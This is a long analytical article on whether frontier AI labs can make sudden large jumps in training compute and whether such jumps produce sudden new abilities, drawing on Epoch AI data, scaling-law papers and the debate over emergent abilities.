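The *Great Eastern* is still a useful comparison, because it was a jump in the size of a project. Grace found little reason for the jump beyond the designer's belief that such a ship would be good. The ship ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about four decades. AlphaGo Zero was a milder case, since DeepMind took four years to exceed it.

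The size of the ship's jump also depends heavily on the assumed trend. The jump is 400 years if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that keeps steepening, and measured against that curve the jump is 11 or 13 years.

A lab's own past growth can be a misleading baseline in the same way. Google and DeepMind's largest training run grew only 1.9-fold in the four years from AlphaGo Zero to Gopher. At that rate, PaLM's fourfold step four months later came about nine years early, just short of what AI Impacts would call a moderate discontinuity. The same step was six months early if the baseline is fivefold growth a year.

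## What allows a large jump, and what prevents one?

A lab can increase a training run's compute by using more chips, using faster chips, training for longer, or raising utilization (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve). Gains from these four sources multiply together.

Epoch AI has estimated how fast each of these has grown in the largest training runs since 2018. The table's last column is a judgement based on the chips and run lengths of known models.

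| Factor | Yearly growth (range) | Share of compute growth | Largest plausible change in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50 to 1.91) | two fifths | tenfold or more |
| Training time | 1.53x (1.37 to 1.71) | a third | threefold, from three months to nine |
| Chip speed | 1.41x (1.36 to 1.48) | a quarter | about threefold, with a new generation |
| Utilization | 1.1x (1.0 to 1.2) | very little | 1.7-fold, from 30% to 50% |

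The ranges are 80% intervals, except for utilization, which has a 90% interval based on only 22 models. The first three medians multiply to 3.6-fold a year. Epoch's direct estimate of growth in training compute is higher, at 4.2-fold a year, because many models lack a figure for at least one factor.

Each recent generation of Nvidia chips has been about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as the one before. But Nvidia sells each generation to many labs at around the same time, so faster chips rarely put one lab far ahead of the others.

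Only an increase in the number of chips can produce a tenfold jump by itself. OpenAI used well over ten times as many chip-hours for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, and Meta did the same for Llama 3.1-405B compared with Llama 2-70B. GPT-4.5's increase in compute came more from faster chips than from additional ones.

### Unused capacity

A lab can enlarge a training run without buying more compute by moving chips from other work. Unused capacity, or compute overhang, is the compute a lab could put into one training run but has not. Few of these chips are idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for labs to report how they use their compute. Its idle category covers only spare chips, downtime and new racks that haven't started work, and makes up 7% of the total in an invented example.

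*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed of the largest company-owned AI supercomputers with the speed that the largest training runs needed, calculated by dividing each run's compute by its duration and assuming 40% utilization. From 2019 to 2025, the largest machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. The owner of such a machine could have used about ten times the record training compute in a run of normal length, without new hardware.

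In practice, the room for a jump was often smaller. The comparison uses each machine's fastest number format, and an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A lab that trained in 16-bit on H100s would therefore have had room for about a fivefold increase. The largest machine and the largest run could also belong to different companies.

Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. That is about 1.5e27 FLOP, nearly seven times the training compute of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's record at the time. OpenAI is one of the site's users. So the hardware for a nearly sevenfold jump existed nine months before OpenAI released Astra, which was a 4.3-fold step.

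How far a lab can jump by reallocating chips depends on the share it used last time. A lab that used 10% of its chips could increase compute at most tenfold, and one that used half could at most double it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's total computing power at about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in mid-2024 on perhaps 63,000 H100s, when it probably had about 200,000, so the run took nearly a third of its chips. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

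This explains much of why OpenAI's record runs have grown more slowly than the industry trend. Its total computing power grew more than eightfold between the two runs, while the part it used for its largest run grew fourfold. If OpenAI had again used nearly a third of its chips, Astra's training compute would have been about twice as large, and the company's record would have grown about fourfold a year since GPT-4.5 instead of 2.6-fold. These shares are rough because the size of the GPT-4.5 cluster is uncertain.

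Location also limits reallocation. OpenAI's chips are spread across many data centres, and a training run works best when its chips are close together, because they constantly exchange results. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Abilene site had computing power equal to about 250,000 H100s from December 2025 to March 2026. That matches Astra's GPUs almost exactly, so the run may have filled the whole site. Developers have linked several campuses for a single run, but this is uncommon, and nobody is known to have done it at the largest scale.

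### What else labs do with their chips

Moving chips to a larger run means taking them from research or from customers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that the final training of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 12% at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest included spending on experiments at various scales, generating training data and training unreleased models.

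A training run's share of a lab's annual research compute makes shifting chips to a larger run look easier than it is. A run that takes 40% of the lab's research chips for three months uses only 10% of the year's research compute, but the lab could put at most 2.5 times as many of its research chips into a three-month run.

A lab behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders what works. This would leave more compute for final runs and could help explain why newcomers sometimes make large jumps. But the evidence is thin. MiniMax's high share of compute used for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and MiniMax's falls to 12% without its Hailuo video models.

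Experiments may also be getting more valuable as AI speeds up research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI tools have the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, each extra chip used for experiments produces about 1.5 times (2^0.55) as much progress as before. That gives a lab a reason to keep chips in research even when it could do a much larger training run.

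Serving customers uses many of the remaining chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. A lab that overestimates demand has chips to spare for training. Anthropic instead had too little capacity in the spring of 2026, and its paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a large surplus of serving chips looked unlikely at the time.

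A lab can quickly change how it divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company says it would expect its own numbers to shift if labs coordinated on slowing down.

### How fast can a lab get more chips?

There are plenty of AI chips outside the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably less than half.

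Renting is the fastest way to get some of the remaining compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, for up to $15 billion a year. The gain was sudden but not very large for Anthropic, which probably already had the equivalent of at least a million H100s. The same deal would have multiplied the computing power of a lab with 30,000 H100s by eleven.

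A leading lab is too large to grow tenfold this way. Ten times OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would have been equivalent to 17 million H100s, roughly all the AI computing power then operating in the world. A leading lab that wants to scale up training tenfold within a few months therefore has to take most of the chips from its own other work.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. But owners switch these sites on in stages, so the number of chips at one site can multiply quickly near the end of construction. In Epoch AI's data, the Abilene site, which OpenAI already uses for training, grew from the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in September 2025 to 510,000 in May 2026. Epoch projected a million by November, which would be about an eightfold increase in 14 months.

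The record for computing power at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. The record for electrical power has grown about 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*. Computing power can grow faster than electrical power because newer chips do more operations per watt.

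The size of the largest data centre also grows unevenly. Colossus 2 is the largest so far, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no data centre to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027, and then projected three larger ones within about three months, ending with Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million in January 2028. A company that trains on its newest site could therefore go a year or more with little extra capacity and then gain a lot at once. Construction delays could shift these dates.

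### What a jump costs

Compute per dollar improves by about 1.49-fold a year on new chips, so a lab that scales up slowly pays less. A run with ten times the compute of the last one costs ten times as much if the lab makes the jump at once, but about 4.5 times as much (10 / 1.49²) if it spreads the increase over two years. The industry's compute grows fivefold a year, so costs should rise about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI reports.

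If Astra ran for 132 days on the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, it used about 790 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $1.6 billion, and probably somewhat less on newer chips. A run ten times as large would cost about $16 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the larger run would take about a third of that. A run 100 times as large would cost $160 billion, more than three years' spending at that rate.

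But budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026 was more than 20 times its spending in all of 2023, according to You's figures. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts yearly growth at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. At fourfold a year, a run that would cost a third of this year's budget would cost a twelfth of next year's, even if chips didn't get any cheaper. So a tenfold jump stays expensive for a year or so, while a hundredfold jump stays unaffordable for longer.

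### Why runs longer than about nine months are inefficient

A lab with a fixed number of chips could simply train for longer. The trouble is that chips and algorithms improve while it trains. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives it more training time, but commits it to older chips and methods. If technology improves at a continuous rate *g*, a run that starts *L* years before the deadline produces effective compute proportional to:

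*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold, which makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The ideal run then lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. If training times then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Labs could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

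The limit on the length of a training run depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. At Epoch's more recent best guess of tenfold a year, the formula gives only 4.6 months. Astra's run was almost that long, at an estimated 132 days, or 4.3 months.

Even at the slower rate, extending a run from 4.3 months to the full 8.6 doubles the raw compute but increases the effective compute available by the deadline by only 21%, because the lab has to start earlier, with older technology. A long run can therefore produce a large jump in FLOP without producing a much better model than a shorter, later run would have.

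The calculation assumes that chips and algorithms stay fixed once a training run begins. Epoch notes that a lab can add new chips partway through with some engineering effort, which makes longer runs more attractive.

### Why labs climb through intermediate sizes

A lab that can afford a hundredfold jump in compute still has to make the training run succeed. Labs usually prepare by training a series of smaller models, fitting a curve that shows how pretraining loss falls as compute increases, and extending that curve to the planned run. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, based on an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes such experiments as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a big run.

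A small error in the curve matters more the further a lab extends it. Suppose loss falls as a power of compute, and the lab overestimates the exponent by a tenth of its assumed value. A run ten times the size of the largest test would then perform only as well as the lab expected from a run with 21% less compute. A run a thousand times the size would perform only as well as expected from one with half the compute, which would waste $8 billion of a $16 billion run.

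A lab can reduce this risk by training intermediate models first. Training one with a hundredth of the final run's compute and another with a tenth adds only 11% to the compute of the final run. If the lab never releases those models, outsiders see only the full jump.

Some problems don't show up on the curve, such as hardware failures, which become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. With equally reliable hardware, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. If each interruption stopped training for ten minutes, the smaller cluster would lose about 5% of its time and the larger one about a third. A lab has to recover from failures faster before such a run is worth starting, and it learns how by running clusters of intermediate size.

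Training can also become unstable at a new scale, with the model's error suddenly rising sharply. Settings that worked for a smaller model, such as how far each update shifts the parameters, may not work for a larger one. The lab also may not have enough good text. If it splits a hundredfold increase in compute evenly between parameters and tokens, it needs ten times as many tokens. Starting from Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion, that would be 156 trillion.

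Labs rarely publish their failures, so it is hard to say how often these problems stop a large run. OpenAI's difficulties with GPT-4.5 suggest that these problems can be serious even with a tenfold increase in compute. GPT-3 is the main counterexample, although OpenAI trained it on a cluster that was small by current standards.

### Could investment suddenly surge?

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, argues that spending could rise sharply once AI's economic value is clear. While that value is uncertain, companies invest less than the technology could repay. When AI can clearly do a large share of paid work, they compete to buy chips and devote more of them to training the best model. Training compute could then grow much faster than its past trend for a few years.

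After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic had a similar burst in 2026. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, and it reportedly doubled its compute spending in the next, from about $3 billion to $6 billion.

The main reply to Davidson is that spending is now too large to multiply many more times. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. This investment already took most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Another tenfold increase would take nearly a tenth of world output. Epoch thinks even doubling spending every year would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

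That reply is convincing for total spending but much less so for a single run. Astra's estimated $1.6 billion is less than 0.2% of $1 trillion, so a lab could spend ten times as much on one model without noticeably changing the total. Finding the chips would be harder. To do ten times Astra's compute in the same 132 days, a lab would need the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s working together, and Colossus 2, the world's largest site, has 1.5 million.

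## Should a jump in compute be expected to bring sudden new abilities?

A jump in training compute lowers a model's average prediction error by a fairly predictable amount. Individual abilities are harder to predict, because models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to usually succeeding within a range of compute that one large step can skip. There is little reason to think that a large step produces more abilities than several small steps to the same total, but it leaves fewer intermediate models in which someone could notice an ability developing.

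### What a jump does to average error

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their pretraining loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on limited text. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

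The team estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406.4, *B* at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. A model that always gave the right token a probability of about 14% would have the same loss.

More compute can shrink only the last two terms, which together make up the reducible loss. If a lab divides its compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, both terms fall at the same rate:

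reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.15)

Here *C* is training compute. A tenfold jump therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and a hundredfold jump removes about half.

These constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula, getting exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 and a higher *E* of 1.82. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.285 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. With the new exponents, reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.18. A separate fit to a different body of web text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), gives the same power.

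| Scale-up ratio | Example | Reducible loss removed (2022 constants) | Reducible loss removed (2024 refit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3x | GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 23% |
| 10x | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 30% | 34% |
| 67x | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 48% | 53% |
| 165x | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 54% | 60% |

The examples only illustrate the size of each step. OpenAI also changed its data and methods between models, so the real reductions will have been different.

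The improvements look small relative to the total loss. Training with ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss from 1.94 to about 1.86, which is like raising the probability of the right token from 14.4% to 15.5%.

The scaling-law formula predicts loss from only the final model's parameters and training tokens, so a lab that scales up compute a hundredfold at once should reach the same loss as a lab that gets there in four steps.

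Loss has stayed on trend across large increases in compute. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it extended an earlier trend in loss by two orders of magnitude of compute and saw only a slight departure, if any, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. A chart discussed in Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) shows that loss was still falling in OpenAI's 2026 base models.

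But a trend can hold without the formula for it giving accurate forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula was poor at predicting the loss of larger runs from smaller ones, and got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula has worked better for its original purpose, dividing compute between parameters and tokens, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the resulting rule of increasing the two about equally.

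That advice corrected an earlier extrapolation by Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3, which had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20. A model can also gain abilities without any jump in compute. Chinchilla used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but scored 67.5%, compared with Gopher's 60%, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects.

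### How a gradual improvement can look sudden

Many useful tasks require a model to get a series of steps right. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 95% per step, the success rate is 8%, and at 99% it is 60%. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would see almost no successes and then a useful ability, although accuracy per step had risen by only nine percentage points.

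How suddenly the ability in this example arrives depends on how much compute it takes to raise accuracy per step from 90% to 99%, though the example is often used to argue that small gains in loss produce sudden abilities. If the error on each step shrank only as fast as average reducible loss, a hundredfold jump in compute would raise accuracy per step to about 95%, and success on the whole task would go from 0.5% to about 7%. Reaching 99% per step would take between half a million and four million times as much compute, depending on the exponents used, so the ability would arrive slowly, over many generations of models.

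Some skills improve much faster than the average. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version added three-digit numbers correctly 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80% of the time. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one used about 13 times as much compute. If error is measured as −ln(success rate), it fell about 11-fold, so the exponent is roughly 0.94 instead of 0.15.

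A smooth curve with that exponent also fits the smaller models. It predicts that GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter version would answer about one problem in 60,000 correctly. OpenAI tested each model on 2,000 problems, so a model that weak would usually have scored zero. Two points can't establish a curve, but steep, steady improvement could explain these results without any sudden change inside the model.

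### Are emergent abilities real?

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) used the addition result as one of its main examples. The Anthropic team argued that developers could predict a model's loss but not its specific abilities. They compared loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to one day's weather. Each task is a tiny part of everything a model can do, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly.

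The other examples came from different labs. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the full 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. In a family of Google models, the share of short programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

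Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. The compute at which abilities appeared varied enormously:

| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
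| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9e19 FLOP |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3e22 FLOP |
| Better mathematics when asked to reason step by step | LaMDA | 1.3e23 FLOP |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1e23 FLOP |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5e24 FLOP |

These figures depend on the model and the method as well as the ability. LaMDA could do eight-digit addition with far less compute than GPT-3 needed for three digits, because its developers had trained it to write out intermediate steps.

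A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets credit only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit produces a sharp rise in the score, as in the 50-step example. They tested this in several ways.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems by how many tokens were wrong. On this measure, the same answers improved gradually with model size instead of sharply. With more test problems, even the small models did better than chance, which the earlier tests had been too small to detect.

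"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question. The jumps disappeared when Google's LaMDA models were rescored with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. The paper also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

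The experiments are good evidence that scoring exaggerates jumps, but a new ability could still surprise users. A sum with three of four digits right is still wrong, so a user would notice little improvement until the model started getting whole sums right. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near zero, but they noted that they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise.

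There is also evidence that some jumps in ability still appear when the score gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during pretraining. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. If abilities have thresholds like this, a larger increase in compute is likely to cross more of them at once.

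Chance can also affect which abilities a model gains. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. On sums longer than those they had trained on, the models fell into two groups, one much better than the other, even on a continuous measure of error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time. Nobody has shown that frontier models behave like these small ones, but if they do, a lab could repeat a large run and get different abilities.

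The scoring explanation probably accounts for most of the early examples, and gaps between models account for some of the rest. OpenAI offered outsiders only four sizes of GPT-3 when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo ran their tests, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A gradual change looks abrupt if it happens within a gap that wide.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-3 and GPT-4

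OpenAI had some reason to expect GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, called in-context learning. GPT-2 had shown a weak form of it, scoring 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI reasoned that the ability might improve strongly with scale, as loss had, and tested this on eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

As expected, average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt included examples. But some individual benchmarks didn't follow this pattern. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, adding examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%. Testing the format only on a small model would therefore not have shown that it helps a larger one.

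OpenAI also once underestimated what more compute could do. GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later managed the task with about eight times GPT-3's compute and no major change to the architecture.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was very accurate.

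Before GPT-4 finished training, the company also registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python programs. This time it extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power of compute, the same kind of curve as in the addition example. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

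OpenAI fitted its curves using only problems that every small model could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The method can therefore predict how fast an existing ability will improve, but it can't predict abilities that the smaller models never display.

OpenAI gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision. In the examples it sees first, the good bets win and the bad bets lose. It then gets a case where the outcome doesn't match the quality of the decision, such as a person who took a bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $10, and lost. The bet was sensible, but a model that has learned to go by the outcome will call it a mistake. Earlier models got worse at this task as they got larger, so extrapolating from their results would have predicted a further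 decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

By 2025 the task was no longer difficult. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy for most of the reasoning models tested.

OpenAI did not publish advance predictions for the exams that drew most of the attention when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 probably used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, but its improvement over GPT-3.5 varied from exam to exam.

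| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bar exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) |
| LeetCode programming problems, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode programming problems, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LeetCode programming problems, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Codeforces programming contest rating | 260 | 392 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

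GPT-4's bar exam score was 40% higher than GPT-3.5's, but its percentile was 80 points higher because most human candidates scored between the two. GPT-4 also solved three hard programming problems, while GPT-3.5 solved none. Results on easier problems suggest that this was part of a broad improvement rather than a new ability.

### How well can labs predict abilities now?

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict than they seem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and twelve benchmarks to trace where predictability is lost.

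On a set of difficult science questions, the log probability that a model gave to the right answer was closely correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the measure also took into account the probabilities of the other options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 6%, but raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 8%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it has become more likely to produce the right answer. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how both probabilities will change. The Brier score, though continuous, has the same problem because it also depends on the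 wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 argument that a continuous score is enough to make progress predictable.

Results since then have been mixed. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a simple power law in training compute. They trained the models themselves at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The result is more encouraging for labs, which can control how their models are trained, than for outsiders, who have to compare models built in different ways.

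As models scale, accuracy rises steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and falls on still others. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier results, rather than assuming that one type of curve fits every task. Across 66 tasks, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for standard S-shaped curves.

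An average error of two points would be very good if it held across a hundredfold jump, but a low average can still include a large miss on one important task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of curves for individual tasks extrapolate reliably, and evidence that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in what they can do. Forecasts of loss are therefore much more reliable than forecasts of any one ability.

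### What a larger step hides

The addition example gives a rough idea of how much improvement a large step can skip over. Success rises from 1% to 80% over about a 26-fold increase in compute. The ability is easy to miss below this window and already useful above it. If a lab always scales up by the same ratio, and the window could fall anywhere along the way, a larger ratio means fewer record models inside the window on average.

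| Scale-up ratio | Average number of models in the window | Chance that no model falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.0 | 0% |
| 10x | 1.4 | 0% |
| 100x | 0.7 | 30% |
| 165x | 0.6 | 36% |

With threefold steps, people would see the ability in about three successive models before it became reliable. With tenfold steps, they would see it in one or two, enough to notice it but barely enough to tell how fast it is improving. With hundredfold steps, there is a substantial chance that one model almost never succeeds and the next usually does. An ability that improves more slowly than addition goes from rare to usual success over a wider range of compute, so a single step is less likely to skip that range.

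A lab can fill the gap by training smaller models with the same methods, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Even then, the second-largest GPT-3 model used a thirteenth of the largest one's compute, and accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between the two. Smaller models also help only if someone tests them for the right ability, often enough to catch rare successes. This is easy for addition, because a computer can check a million answers. It is much harder for tasks that take a model hours to complete and need an expert to grade, and many of the abilities that matter most for safety testing involve such tasks.

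## How closely have measured capabilities followed compute inside the labs?

Measured capabilities have followed compute only loosely. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved enormously on benchmarks while their pretraining loss hardly changed. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, but benchmark scores kept rising at about the same pace as before, at least until July. Outsiders could see this only after OpenAI published loss curves for its models on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic did the same for its own on December 4.

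### What the two labs published

OpenAI's curve appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by the company's chief scientist. Pachocki argues that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. The curve covers base models, which have finished pretraining but have had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It includes 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI tested all 13 on the same text from its own codebase, which it kept out of their training data.

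OpenAI calls its measure log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. The table converts each value into a typical probability. The values come from a summary of the essay, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
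| below 0.80 | over 45% | recent models |
| about 0.76 | 47% | a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further "transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects but has not yet seen |

Except in the last row, OpenAI matched these abilities to loss levels after the fact. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The mathematics result is also hard to attribute to pretraining alone, because labs normally give such models extensive reinforcement learning before using them on hard problems.

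Kaplan published Anthropic's curve alongside his models' scores on a capability index. Loss falls over time in both companies' charts, but the values aren't comparable between charts. Some text is much easier to predict than other text, so the same model would get different losses on different held-out data.

Average loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage of code equally well, each with a total loss of 27 units. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 30 tokens and the other's splits it into 25 longer ones, their average losses are 0.90 and 1.08. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) therefore suggests looking mainly at how loss changes within one lab's family of models.

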